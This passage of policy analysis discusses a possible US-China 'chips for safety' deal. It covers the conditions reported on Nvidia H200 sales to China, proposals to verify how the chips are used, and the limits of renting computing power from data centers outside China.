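Most Americans who discuss a "chips for safety" deal reject it, and nobody seems to have published detailed terms. The conditions that the US government already places on sales of Nvidia's H200 to China give some idea of what such a deal might look like. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, an independent US laboratory had to check each shipment, and buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes. None of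 these conditions concerns the safety of the models that Chinese companies train on the chips.

A more promising trade might be to let China buy chips if the United States can check how they are used, which it cannot do now. Baker and colleagues suggest that such checks could let the United States meet its security aims without banning sales to whole countries. Even Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who want strict controls on chips, would offer countries that join their agreement access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

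Even then, China could stop admitting inspectors and keep the chips. Renting it computing power from data centers outside China would partly solve this, since the owner could cut off a customer who broke the rules. But in November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to American chips.
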